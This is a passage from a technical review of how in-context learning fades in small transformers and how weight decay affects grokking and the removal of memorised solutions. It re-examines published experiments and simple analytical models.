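Singh and colleagues concluded from the sweep that the ICL circuit has a smaller norm than the IWL circuit, but they did not measure either norm. The inference is reasonable, because a penalty on squared weights should favour the solution with the smaller norm. But a penalty also affects how fast a network learns, so it might have delayed IWL even if the ICL circuit's norm was no smaller. The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it covered, which a comparison of total norms would not show.

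To study the effect of width, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve. They could have directly compared the norms of these networks at equal logits, the same kind of test that Varma and colleagues ran on modular addition, but the paper reports only the networks' accuracies.

Norm pressure does not explain the fading, whatever the missing measurement would have shown. If ICL has the smaller norm, norm pressure protects it. If ICL has the larger norm, the penalty should have made it fade sooner, but the opposite happened.

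An implicit bias towards small weights remains possible, since it would act without any penalty. But it would have to favour the replacement in the same network where an explicit penalty on squared weights favours ICL. That could happen if the bias depends on a different measure of weight size, by which ICL needs larger weights than the replacement.

### Fading in a two-layer network

The 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues show the fading in a network small enough to analyze part by part. It had two attention layers and none of the other layers that transformers usually contain. Each sequence had two labelled items and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. A pretrained image network supplied fixed representations of the drawings. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 32 sequences per step. The paper lists no weight decay, and according to the code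 guide, none of the experiments used dropout, another common regularization method.

ICL appeared, dominated for a while, then gave way to CIWL, which persisted when the researchers extended the run to 16 times its original length.

ICL and CIWL share most of the second layer, so any difference in norm must come mainly from the first. Attending to the current position, as CIWL does, does not obviously need smaller weights than attending to the previous one.

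The overlap does help explain why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained the network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only ICL could work. The network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned ICL quickly when they gave it the finished second layer and output weights of a network that had settled on CIWL. ICL seems to emerge early in ordinary training because it can use parts that are developing for CIWL.

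CIWL does not depend on ICL in the same way. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed at about the same pace. They also trained networks to use CIWL on sequences where ICL was useless, then switched to the standard sequences, where either would work. If CIWL was only partly formed at the switch, ICL appeared for a time and then faded. If CIWL was fully formed, ICL did not appear. The networks therefore ended up using CIWL from several starting points.

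### A model in which the loss decides

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a model with four vectors. Vector a belongs only to ICL, d belongs only to CIWL, and both mechanisms use b and c. Let E₁ be the error of the ICL mechanism, which is zero when a, b and c have reached their target values, and let E₂ be the same for CIWL with d, b and c. Gradient descent then lowers

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + γ‖a‖²‖d‖²

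Because of the product, a network can reduce its loss by improving either mechanism. The last term penalises keeping both a and d, which represents the competition for the first layer. This term is zero when either vector is zero, so it does not favour the smaller of the two. CIWL is slower to learn because d has 160 entries, while a has 20.

If μ is zero, completing either mechanism brings the loss to zero. If μ is 0.1, completing ICL leaves a loss of 0.1 × E₂, which only CIWL can remove. In simulations, ICL formed first in both cases, but it stayed when μ was zero and faded as CIWL grew when μ was 0.1. Neither simulation included weight decay, and a small difference in the achievable loss is enough to make the faster mechanism transient.

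Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), attributes the fading to competition from later strategies that crowd out ICL. Competition explains why the two mechanisms cannot both stay at full strength, but not which one will lose. In the model, that depends on μ.

### Making ICL permanent without a penalty

Based on the model, ICL should last if it can fit the training data as well as CIWL does. Singh and colleagues found a reason why it normally fits worse. ICL has to connect a query to another drawing of the same character, and some pairs of drawings look more alike than others, whereas CIWL connects the query to a label that never changes.

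This variation raises the loss even when every answer is right. Suppose the probability of the right label is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the strength of the match. If s is always 4, the cross-entropy is about 0.018. If s is 2 for half the sequences and 6 for the other half, the average strength is the same, but the average cross-entropy is about 0.065, because the weak matches raise the loss more than the strong ones lower it. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy with ICL and still lower its loss by moving to a strategy whose match strength varies less.

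To remove the difference, the researchers used the same drawing for the query and the matching item in the context. Each class still had 20 drawings, so storing its label was as hard as before. ICL emerged and stayed, and accuracy on the flip test reached 1, which means pure ICL.

They repeated the change in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, where three of the eight context items now matched the query exactly. ICL again showed no sign of declining. This second result is weaker because ICL had not fully faded in the comparison network by the end of its run.

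Exact matches might also let ICL work with smaller weights, since a network does not have to amplify an identical match as much. The experiment alone therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a better fit from that of a smaller norm. But no weight penalty was listed for these networks, so a smaller norm could have helped ICL only through an implicit bias. The explanation based on a difference in loss does not need an implicit bias, and it led the researchers to try the intervention.

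### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that the network learns the general solution first because it is simpler, even if the replacement fits better from the start. In their account, training at first favors simple solutions and gradually gives more weight to how well each one fits.

The experiments tested this on three tasks. In one, each sequence records the colours of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network has to predict the next colour. A memorising strategy works out which of the known urns the balls came from. A general strategy counts how often each colour has appeared so far and adds one to each count, which works for any urn. The other tasks were the linear-rule task and a classification task with labelled items.

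After N steps of training, the log-odds of the memorising strategy over the general one are

η = γN^(1−s)ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss, and ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising. Since η starts out negative, the general strategy dominates at first. The first term grows with N while the second stays fixed, so memorising takes over when they are equal, at

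N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−s))

If s is 0.5, halving the memorising strategy's advantage in loss makes the general solution last four times as long. With more urns, the memorising strategy becomes more complex and its advantage shrinks, so the time until the general solution fades should grow faster than the number of urns. The trained networks showed this pattern.

Wurgaft and colleagues based the complexity in this formula on program size rather than a weight norm. They wrote each strategy as a short computer program, added any data it needed, such as the list of urns, and measured the size of the result after compression. They then raised this size to a power fitted to the network's behaviour. With three fitted numbers for each set of training runs, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including those under conditions left out of the fitting. For the linear-rule task, it accounted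 for 97% of the variation on average.

Simplicity has opposite effects in this account and in the norm-pressure account. Norm pressure removes the first solution because the second is simpler, meaning it needs smaller weights. The formula favors the first solution early on because that solution is simpler, and eventually favors the second because its loss is lower.

The formula also suggests why a penalty could make ICL last, although Wurgaft and colleagues did not test this. A penalty in the loss applies at every step, so it reduces ΔL instead of adding to the fixed term ΔK. If the memorising strategy's extra penalty is larger than its advantage in fit, the first term becomes negative and memorising never takes over. If the extra penalty is smaller, it only delays the switch to memorising. This matches the 2023 sweep, except at the strongest penalties, if the more complex strategy also has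 the larger norm.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation but uses a different measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient. This measure depends on how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a solution, and is roughly a count of the parameters the solution actually uses.

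Two-layer transformers were trained on the linear-rule task with Adam and no weight decay. With 16 to 128 training rules, the network first approached ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, and then specialised in the rules it had seen. Its error on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 of 150,000 with 16 training rules, and at step 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more, the network approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

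As expected, the measured complexity of the specialised solution rose with the number of rules and passed that of the general solution around the point where the fading began. It levelled off above 32 rules, which the theory did not predict. The theory also implies that the network should eventually move away from ridge regression for any finite number of rules. Carroll and colleagues did not know why it had not, and suggested limited capacity or too little training among the possible reasons.

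Their experiment used squared error, which, unlike cross-entropy, cannot be lowered indefinitely by making outputs larger. A general solution still faded, so fading requires neither weight decay nor an implicit bias from ever-growing weights.

However, this trade-off explains a change from a simple solution to a complex one that fits better. In grokking, the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits equally well, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the main terms of their theory do not account for this. An explanation that works for in-context learning may therefore explain little about modular addition.

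### Decay settings across the studies

The table shows weight decay alongside what happened to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues do not state the weight decay they used, but they trained with Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a program that sets it to zero by default, and changed only the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and warm-up.

| Study | Task | Weight decay | General solution |
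|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Character labels, 12 layers | None | Faded |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Same | Moderate L2 penalty | Faded more slowly or persisted |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Same | L2 coefficient above 0.0001 | Faded, with no rise in IWL |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Character labels, two layers | None listed | Gave way to CIWL |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Same, with exact matches | None listed | Persisted |
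| Carroll and colleagues | Linear rules, two layers | 0 | Faded with 16 to 128 rules, persisted with 362 or more |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, linear rules, classification | 0 by default | Faded at intermediate numbers of tasks |

Four studies show ICL fading without weight decay, on several tasks and with two kinds of loss. The evidence that a penalty preserves ICL is much narrower. It comes from the 2023 sweep, which used one type of network, one optimizer and two seeds per setting.

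Other researchers have also reported transient ICL. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Park and colleagues for sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues cites Anand and colleagues for another setting. These reports show that ICL also fades on tasks that don't use labelled drawings, but they don't by themselves show what weight decay does.

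Wurgaft and colleagues also note that earlier work often used weight decay to make solutions fade within a practical training time. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's model, which penalises the copying mechanism specifically, but in the 2023 sweep a moderate penalty on the whole network had the opposite effect. Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate during their own longest experiments, with 256 and 512 urns, instead of using weight decay. The general solution still faded in runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, although later than their formula predicted.

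### Language models

No published experiment appears to have trained language models with and without weight decay and tracked ICL throughout. The closest result in the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues is the fading of ICL on LLaMA's word representations, but the transformers were small and the sequences still consisted of items and labels.

In their work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that training with weight decay gave better models, but the advantage appeared only late in training. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be when ICL would otherwise have faded. Better overall performance could have many causes, so the comparison does not show that weight decay preserved ICL.

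A removal test in a language model might also need a very long run. In the small transformers, ICL faded more slowly, within limits, when there were more classes and when some classes were much more common than others. Language has both properties. If ICL survived in a language model without weight decay, training might again have stopped too soon to show it fading.

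## Whole-network removal in grokking experiments

In grokking, stronger weight decay usually makes a network move from memorisation to the general rule sooner. Grokking does not require weight decay, though, since networks can generalise without it, sometimes while their weights keep growing. It is less clear whether the memorised solution disappears without decay, because most of these experiments measured only test accuracy.

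### Early results

The first paper on grokking, by Power and colleagues, included a division run without weight decay that took nearly a million steps to generalise. Varma and colleagues note that the paper also showed that generalisation took longer as decay weakened.

*Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), connected grokking to the size of the weights. In Varma and colleagues' summary, networks that start with very large weights memorise quickly, but regularisation takes a long time to shrink the weights to a "Goldilocks zone" where the networks generalise. Large starting weights produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic.

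Nanda and colleagues tracked the cleanup phase, when the memorised components disappear, by recalculating the loss with only the rotation frequencies kept and again with those frequencies deleted. The first calculation showed how well the general circuit worked by itself, and the second showed how much the network still relied on memorisation. Norm pressure is mainly an explanation of the cleanup, since the general circuit could form for other reasons. Varma and colleagues cite the regularisation appendix of the Nanda study for the observation that grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to produce.

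### Decay sweeps on modular addition

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table for P = 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random seeds for each decay coefficient. They counted a network as having memorised when its training accuracy passed 99%, and as having generalised when its test accuracy passed 99%. The last column below is calculated from the adjusted times they reported.

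| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise | Approximate delay after memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | None by 15,000 | |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | None by 15,000 | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | None | |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, the total time fell about sixfold, whereas a time proportional to 1/λ would have fallen tenfold. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to the weight norms, because networks under stronger decay have smaller weights when they finish memorising.

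The numbers do not support this. The delay law depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norm at memorisation and the squared norm after grokking. This logarithm rose from 1.94 at λ = 0.1 to 2.28 at λ = 1.0, so the law predicts an 8.5-fold fall in the delay after memorising. The measured delay fell about twelvefold. The total time fell by less because it includes the time to memorise, which grew from roughly 600 steps to 1,100 as decay got stronger.

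The simple 1/λ rule fits these delays better than the full law. Across the four coefficients, the delay multiplied by λ stays between about 990 and 1,260. The adjusted time, which corrects for the norm ratio, ranges from 434 to 625, a proportionally wider spread.

Two other results from the same study also limit how far the law can be trusted. Networks took 3.5 times as long to grok modular multiplication as addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm of the memorised multiplication table, but the law predicts a factor of only about 1.5 from their measured norms and shrinkage rates. Under the law, lowering the learning rate should also have the same effect as weakening the decay, since both slow the shrinkage equally. When Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the time to generalise rose by a factor of 119, from 840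 steps to about 100,000.

Other sweeps also found that networks take longer to generalise under weaker decay, but the size of the effect varied. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on the same addition table. Raising λ 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0, cut the time to generalise 13-fold, from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention in 384 configurations and found that the time scaled as λ^(−0.64). On that estimate, cutting decay to a tenth makes the time to generalise only 4.4 times as long.

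Kataria's exponent is probably too small. The main fit covers only the 297 runs that generalised and leaves out the 59 that had not by the 150,000-step limit. Most of those 59 used weak decay. Fewer than 60% of runs generalised at λ = 0.1, while nearly all did at λ = 1.0 and above. Leaving out the longest waits makes the effect of decay look weaker than it is.

### The best coefficient under SGD and AdamW

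The range of useful weight decay coefficients depends on the optimizer. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and kept λ = 1.0, all five networks failed to memorise because decay shrank their weights almost to zero before they had learned anything. Unlike SGD, AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight. This enlarges small gradients, so a network can memorise despite strong decay.

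Manir and Rupa (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, 2026) varied weight decay (λ) with SGD and AdamW on modular addition, training on 20% of the addition table with three seeds per setting. With SGD, a four-layer network without attention generalised fastest at λ = 0.001, after an average delay of about 25,000 steps. At λ = 0.002, it could not memorise the training data within 60,000 steps. With AdamW, a one-layer transformer generalised fastest at λ = 5.0, after about 24,000 steps. They conclude that the transformer needs decay 5,000 times as strong.

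Most of this gap comes from how the optimizers apply the coefficient. One step of decay removes 0.003% of each weight under SGD, with its learning rate of 0.03, and 0.5% under AdamW, with its learning rate of 0.001, which is about 170 times as much. The study's standard SGD settings also include momentum of 0.9, which carries earlier updates forward and makes a steady pull ten times as strong. If the sweep used momentum, the difference in shrinkage falls to about 17-fold. The two networks also had different architectures, so the remaining difference is not due to the optimizer alone.

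The best weight decay for AdamW might be anywhere from λ = 0.5 to λ = 5.0. In runs with five seeds, the transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1.0 and λ = 5.0. The three-seed sweep gave 35,000 steps at 0.5, 44,000 at 1.0 and 65,000 at 2.0, with large differences between seeds.

Manir and Rupa's transformer generalised in all three runs at λ = 2.0 and all three at λ = 5.0, values at which Truong and colleagues' transformer mostly failed to generalise. Manir and Rupa's model was four times as wide, trained on a smaller share of the table, and had up to 400,000 steps. Truong and colleagues normally stopped at 50,000 steps, less than the average delay that Manir and Rupa found at λ = 2.0. Strong decay may therefore have slowed some of the failed runs without making generalisation impossible.

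### Slow runs and failed runs

A run that ends before the network generalises gives only a lower bound on the delay. In Truong and colleagues' sweep, the runs at λ = 0.01 ended at 15,000 steps. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, the 12,100-step delay at λ = 0.1 implies a delay of about 121,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and 1.2 million at λ = 0.001. The runs at λ = 0.01 would then have ended before the network generalised, even if weight decay was working as the theory predicts.

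Truong and colleagues instead attribute the failures to decay that was too weak to create a gap between the norm at memorisation and the norm afterwards. But they measured the later norm in networks that had not generalised. At λ = 0.01, the squared norm fell from 14,686 to 11,877, which on a logarithmic scale is about 11% of the fall that accompanied grokking at λ = 0.1. Those runs stopped after about 12% of the predicted time, so their weights were shrinking at about the predicted rate.

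The SGD sweep by Manir and Rupa has the same problem, despite a much longer step limit. The average delay was 25,333 steps at λ = 0.001, 45,333 at 0.0005 and 220,000 at 0.0001, roughly proportional to 1/λ. At λ = 0.00005, that pattern gives a delay of about 440,000 steps, but the runs ended at 400,000. Only one of the three networks generalised, after a delay of 388,000 steps. None did at λ = 0.00001, where the expected delay is over two million steps. Manir and Rupa describe too little decay as preventing generalisation, but their results fit slow generalisation just as well.

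A sharp threshold in λ can also come from the length of the run. Verma fitted a curve to 210 runs and placed the boundary between memorising and generalising at λ = 0.0158. In a separate sweep of four arithmetic operations over 10,000 passes through the data, 7 of 40 runs still generalised at λ = 0.003, about a fifth of that value. Verma also estimated a boundary of 0.0124 from the decay a network needs to shrink its weights within a fixed training time, which implies that a longer run would have a lower boundary.

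Kataria makes the stronger claim that generalisation is suppressed when λ is below about 1.0, however long training lasts. The evidence does not establish this, because runs were limited to 150,000 steps and some at λ = 0.1, the lowest value tested, generalised within that limit.

Differences between seeds make short runs even less reliable. Manir and Rupa trained five copies of a two-layer network with the same settings. Three generalised after delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, one took 210,000, and one had not generalised by 400,000. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets just above the size at which memorising and the general rule should be equally efficient. Some stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. The researchers guessed that many of the unfinished runs would have improved with more training.

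The sweeps also indicate how long a zero-decay run might have to last. In the earlier formula, 1/T = a + bλ, a is the constant rate that would remain without decay. Truong and colleagues' delays at λ = 0.1 and 1.0 give a value of a slightly below zero, so the sweep shows no sign of another pressure towards generalisation. But a rate of one in a million, roughly that implied by the original division run, would be only about 1% of the rate at λ = 0.1, too small to distinguish from random differences between seeds.

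### Generalisation with zero decay and growing weights

Some networks have generalised without weight decay, which is the clearest evidence that it is not strictly necessary. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) observed grokking in two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic with plain gradient descent, squared error and no regularisation. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) includes a run that started with weights eight times their normal size and generalised with zero decay.

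In some cases the weights grow while the network generalises. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then rose quickly and peaked at around a million steps, and the weight norm increased throughout. They report that Golechha (2024) had observed grokking on real-world data with zero decay and a rising norm.

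These results contradict a simple threshold account, in which a network generalises once its weights have shrunk to a certain size. Experiments with weight decay can seem to support that account, but decay would probably have lowered the norm anyway. Across five such networks of equal width, Manir and Rupa found that the typical weight size at generalisation was always between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Kataria, also using decay, found that the norm fell between memorisation and generalisation in all 14 runs with a clear delay, to a median of 42% of its earlier value.

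A rising total norm does not rule out every version of norm pressure. Circuit efficiency compares norms at equal output, so a network can become more efficient while its norm rises if its output also grows enough. In a simple three-layer network, doubling the output by scaling up all the weights equally raises the norm by 26%. If the output doubles while the norm rises by only 20%, the network has become more efficient. Testing this would require measuring both the norm and the output.

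Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it depends on weight decay. To address this, they propose an implicit bias that could act without weight decay, but the experiments in which the norm rises do not show that it does.

A fourth study that found rising norms is less relevant than its conclusions suggest. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue that grokking needs neither weight decay nor falling norms. They first trained a transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a second transformer, on the same tasks modulo 107, to match the first one's output probabilities (distillation). The second network generalised without weight decay, even when trained on only 20% of the table, and its norm rose.

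But the first network had already learned the general method, and its outputs gave the second network information that the training answers do not contain. Without distillation, the zero-decay networks trained on 30% of the table had not generalised after 15,000 steps, while those with decay had. The study shows that a network can reach a general solution as its norm rises, but not that removing decay from ordinary training gives the same result.

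### A model in which the training loss removes memorisation

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to follow the memorising weights directly. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1. One input feature equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but faintly when ε is small. The other d features, collected in a list z, are random noise. The model's output is

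f = θy + w·z, with θ = εuv

where u, v and the list w are the weights. The general solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. The weights w can memorise part of the training set by using chance correlations between the noise and the labels.

Training lowers the squared error. The noise weights adjust quickly, while u and v grow slowly because their gradients are proportional to ε. At first, the model therefore fits the labels mainly by using noise. If b is the best fit from noise alone, the memorising weights soon settle near

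w = (1 − θ)b

As θ grows towards 1, less of the label is left to fit with the noise, and w shrinks towards zero. This happens at λ = 0, because relying less on the noise lowers the training loss.

High training accuracy can come long before high test accuracy. In one experiment with 400 examples and 360 noise features, test accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. At θ = 0.5, it would be only about 63%.

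The general solution also has the larger norm. Producing θ = 1 requires u² + v² to be at least 2/ε, which is 200 when ε is 0.01. The squared norm of b is only about 9 in this experiment. The weights therefore grow as the model generalises, and weight decay opposes the change. With decay, θ ends at

1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. Here q is the share of the labels' variation that noise cannot fit, about 0.1 in this experiment. At ε = 0.01, a coefficient of 0.001 brings the final θ down to zero, and the model never generalises. At λ = 0.0001, θ would end at 0.9, which is enough for 95% test accuracy.

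The model shows that a memorised solution can fade without any norm pressure. It uses squared error and its weights settle at finite values, so the fading is not caused by the endless growth of logits under cross-entropy. Boursier and colleagues knew of no case of grokking in regression without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob's task and Gromov's are classification, not regression, but their results show that squared error does not by itself make weight decay necessary for grokking.

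The result depends on having fewer noise features than training examples. The memorising weights then cannot fit the data perfectly, and the remaining error drives θ up. With more noise features than examples, these weights can fit the data perfectly, so no error remains to drive θ up, and test accuracy ends at chance. In this model, grokking therefore occurs at zero decay because the general solution fits better, which resembles the explanation for the fading of ICL. The model does not explain why a network would leave a memorised solution that already fits perfectly.

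### Test accuracy and the memorising circuit

A network can reach perfect test accuracy while keeping its memorising circuit. Suppose that on every test example, the general circuit adds 10 to the logit of the right label and the memorising circuit adds 6 to the logit of a wrong one. The network answers correctly because 10 is larger than 6. If the general circuit's contribution had grown from 4 to 10, test accuracy would have risen from zero to 100% with no change in the memorising circuit.

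This matters most at zero weight decay, where nothing explicitly shrinks a circuit that is no longer useful. When the network generalises, the memorised solution may have faded, or the general one may only have outgrown it, and test accuracy can't be used to tell which.

Few studies made the necessary measurement:

- Nanda and colleagues measured it in networks with weight decay, by deleting the rotation frequencies and recalculating the loss.
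- Truong and colleagues measured the share of the output outside the frequencies that the finished network uses. It fell from about 12% before grokking to 0.25% afterwards, in five runs at λ = 1.0.
- Gning and Dohmatob tracked the memorising weights at zero decay, but in their simplified model.

Even the second measurement is indirect. Before grokking, 88% of the networks' output was already at the final frequencies, but they still gave wrong answers on test examples, so some of that 88% may have come from memorisation.

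Manir and Rupa examined frequencies only after grokking. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the transformer's representation of the input numbers and about 75% in the networks without attention. The remaining 25% in those networks could be left over from memorisation or part of a less tidy general circuit.

The experiments on MNIST recorded test accuracy, norms and several overall properties of the weights and activations, none of which isolates a memorising circuit. A good test would train a modular addition network without weight decay until it generalises, then delete the rotation frequencies and check whether it still gets the training examples right, which would show that the memorised solution has survived.

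### Ungrokking and late collapse

The general solution can also disappear when training continues on a dataset below the critical size, an effect called ungrokking. Varma and colleagues reproduced ungrokking on nine tasks besides modular addition.

An ungrokking run at exactly zero decay would be a stricter test of their theory than the comparison of decay strengths described earlier. The general circuit fits the whole table, so it already fits the smaller dataset. Under the theory, nothing would push the network back to memorisation without a penalty. If test accuracy fell anyway, some other pressure would have to favour memorisation on small datasets. If accuracy stayed high through a long enough run, that would be good evidence that decay causes ungrokking.

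Networks can also lose the general solution when the dataset stays the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued their zero-decay MNIST run to ten million steps, ten times as long as it took to reach peak test accuracy. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to about 50%. The network kept part of its ability, since chance is 10% for ten digits, although the paper describes the fall as a return to chance. Prakash and Martin also found a late collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

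Norm pressure cannot explain the MNIST collapse, because the run had no weight decay and the norm was still rising. In a comparison run with weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly from its peak and then levelled off. Weight decay therefore seems to have preserved the general solution, as a moderate penalty did for in-context learning.

Prakash and Martin connect the collapse to irregularities they call correlation traps. To find them, they randomly shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which should remove any learned pattern, and look for directions that remain much stronger than chance would produce. Traps became more common as test accuracy fell, and some corresponded to individual training images. Weight decay reduced both the traps and the fall in accuracy. This suggests a new kind of memorisation late in training, but the evidence is a correlation, and weight decay might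 affect traps and accuracy separately.

Weight decay does not always stop a network from losing its general solution late in training. Verma trained 20 transformers on modular addition for 20,000 passes through the data, five at each of four decay strengths. At the end, all five runs still generalised at λ = 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. In one run at λ = 1.0, test accuracy had fallen to 46%. Five runs per setting are too few to show whether stronger decay makes collapse more likely.

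Truong and colleagues call the change to the general solution irreversible because the part of the output outside the final frequencies stayed small for 5,000 steps after grokking. Verma's runs lasted at least 180,000 steps and the MNIST run lasted ten million, so 5,000 steps is too short to rule out a later collapse.

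## Applying weight decay to some layers and not others

Weight decay on the whole network affects both the in-context learning (ICL) circuit and the circuit that competes with it, so it can both help and hurt ICL. Researchers can separate these effects by applying decay to only some layers. Decay helps ICL last when applied to the layers that probably store associations, but not when applied to the attention layers, where it made ICL fade sooner in one small transformer.

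### Selective decay in the 12-layer network

In a transformer layer, self-attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. ICL depends on attention, because the network has to find the matching item elsewhere in the sequence.

Singh and colleagues (2023) applied weight decay to only one part of the network at a time, either the self-attention layers, the MLP layers, or the image network that turns drawings into vectors. ICL still faded when the decay was on the self-attention layers, but it faded less when the decay was on the MLP layers or the image network.

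Their explanation draws on earlier studies of language models that located stored facts in the MLP layers. If the associations between characters and labels are also stored there, weight decay on the MLP layers weakens in-weights learning (IWL) without directly weakening ICL. They take this as further evidence that, without decay, ICL fades because IWL competes with it.

This depends on where the network stores what it memorizes, which the selective runs did not measure. The two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025 had no MLP layers, yet it stored labels for 12,800 classes and still lost ICL. A one-layer version stored them too. Adding MLPs to the two-layer network increased pure IWL in the runs with few classes and few drawings per class, so MLPs seem to help with storage, but a network can store labels without them. If attention holds some of the memorized labels in the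 12-layer network, decay on attention weakens both ICL and the strategy that competes with it, and the continued fading does not show how much it weakened each.

The image network also doesn't fit well, because it is not one of the layers where the earlier studies found stored facts. It may have helped IWL by giving all drawings of the same character similar vectors, but that would also have made matching easier for ICL.

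### A smaller task with exact copies

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies a network simple enough that the effect of weight decay on each part can be calculated. The items are K random vectors of 63 numbers, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contains 100 labelled items followed by a target, an exact copy of one of them without its label. The network can predict the target's label by copying it from the matching item, which is in-context learning (ICL), or by remembering it, which is in-weights learning (IWL). New items test ICL, and familiar items with no copy in the context test IWL.

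The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. It memorised the labels and never learned ICL when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, but learned ICL first when there were far more. Nguyen and Reddy explain this as a race between memorising and learning ICL. The time to learn ICL grows in proportion to context length, while the time to memorise grows roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so doubling K makes memorising take about 1.6 times as long.

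In very long runs, ICL accuracy fell back to chance, provided that the attention parameters had heavier decay than the MLP.

### The additive model

To explain the fading, Nguyen and Reddy simplified the network to two independent parts whose outputs are summed. The MLP takes only the target as input and adds φ to the logit of the correct label. Attention compares the target with the context items, averages their labels weighted by how well each item matches the target, and multiplies the result by a strength w.

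A second number, β, sets how sharply attention favours the match. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the exact copy receives about e^β/(e^β + 99) of the attention, which is 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. Once the network has learned ICL, the model treats this share as 100%, and attention adds w to the logit of the right label.

The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(φ + w))), so the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−(φ + w))). When φ + w is well above zero, this is close to e^(−φ)e^(−w). With a penalty on w alone, the average loss becomes

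loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + (λ_w/2)w²

where c₃ is the average of e^(−φ) over the training items. It starts near 1, when the MLP knows nothing, and falls as the MLP memorises. Gradient descent then changes w at the rate

dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λ_w w

The first term is the benefit of trusting the copied label more. It shrinks as the MLP memorises, because less loss remains to remove. The second term is the pull of decay, which does not depend on what the MLP knows. The two balance when

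w e^w = c₃/λ_w

which gives w = W(c₃/λ_w). Here W is the Lambert function, which returns the number x for which x e^x equals its input. Memorisation is slow, so w stays close to this balance point as c₃ falls.

| c₃ | φ, if equal for all items | w at λ_w = 0.001 | w at λ_w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

At λ_w = 0.001, copying alone initially gives the right label a probability of 99.5%. This falls to 64% when c₃ reaches 0.001 and to 50.2% when c₃ reaches 0.00001, by which point ICL has gone. In general, ICL fades when c₃ falls to about the size of λ_w. Weaker decay therefore delays the fading until the MLP has memorised more thoroughly. It also slows memorisation, whose rate is proportional to e^(−w), because a network that already copies well has little error left to learn from.

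At λ_w = 0, only the first term remains. It is always positive, so the strength w keeps growing, though ever more slowly. With c₃ fixed at 1, w would take about 150 times as long to grow from 5 to 10 as it took to reach 5. In this model, ICL disappears only with decay on w, and any positive amount eventually removes it if the MLP memorises well enough.

### Decay on attention in the trained transformer

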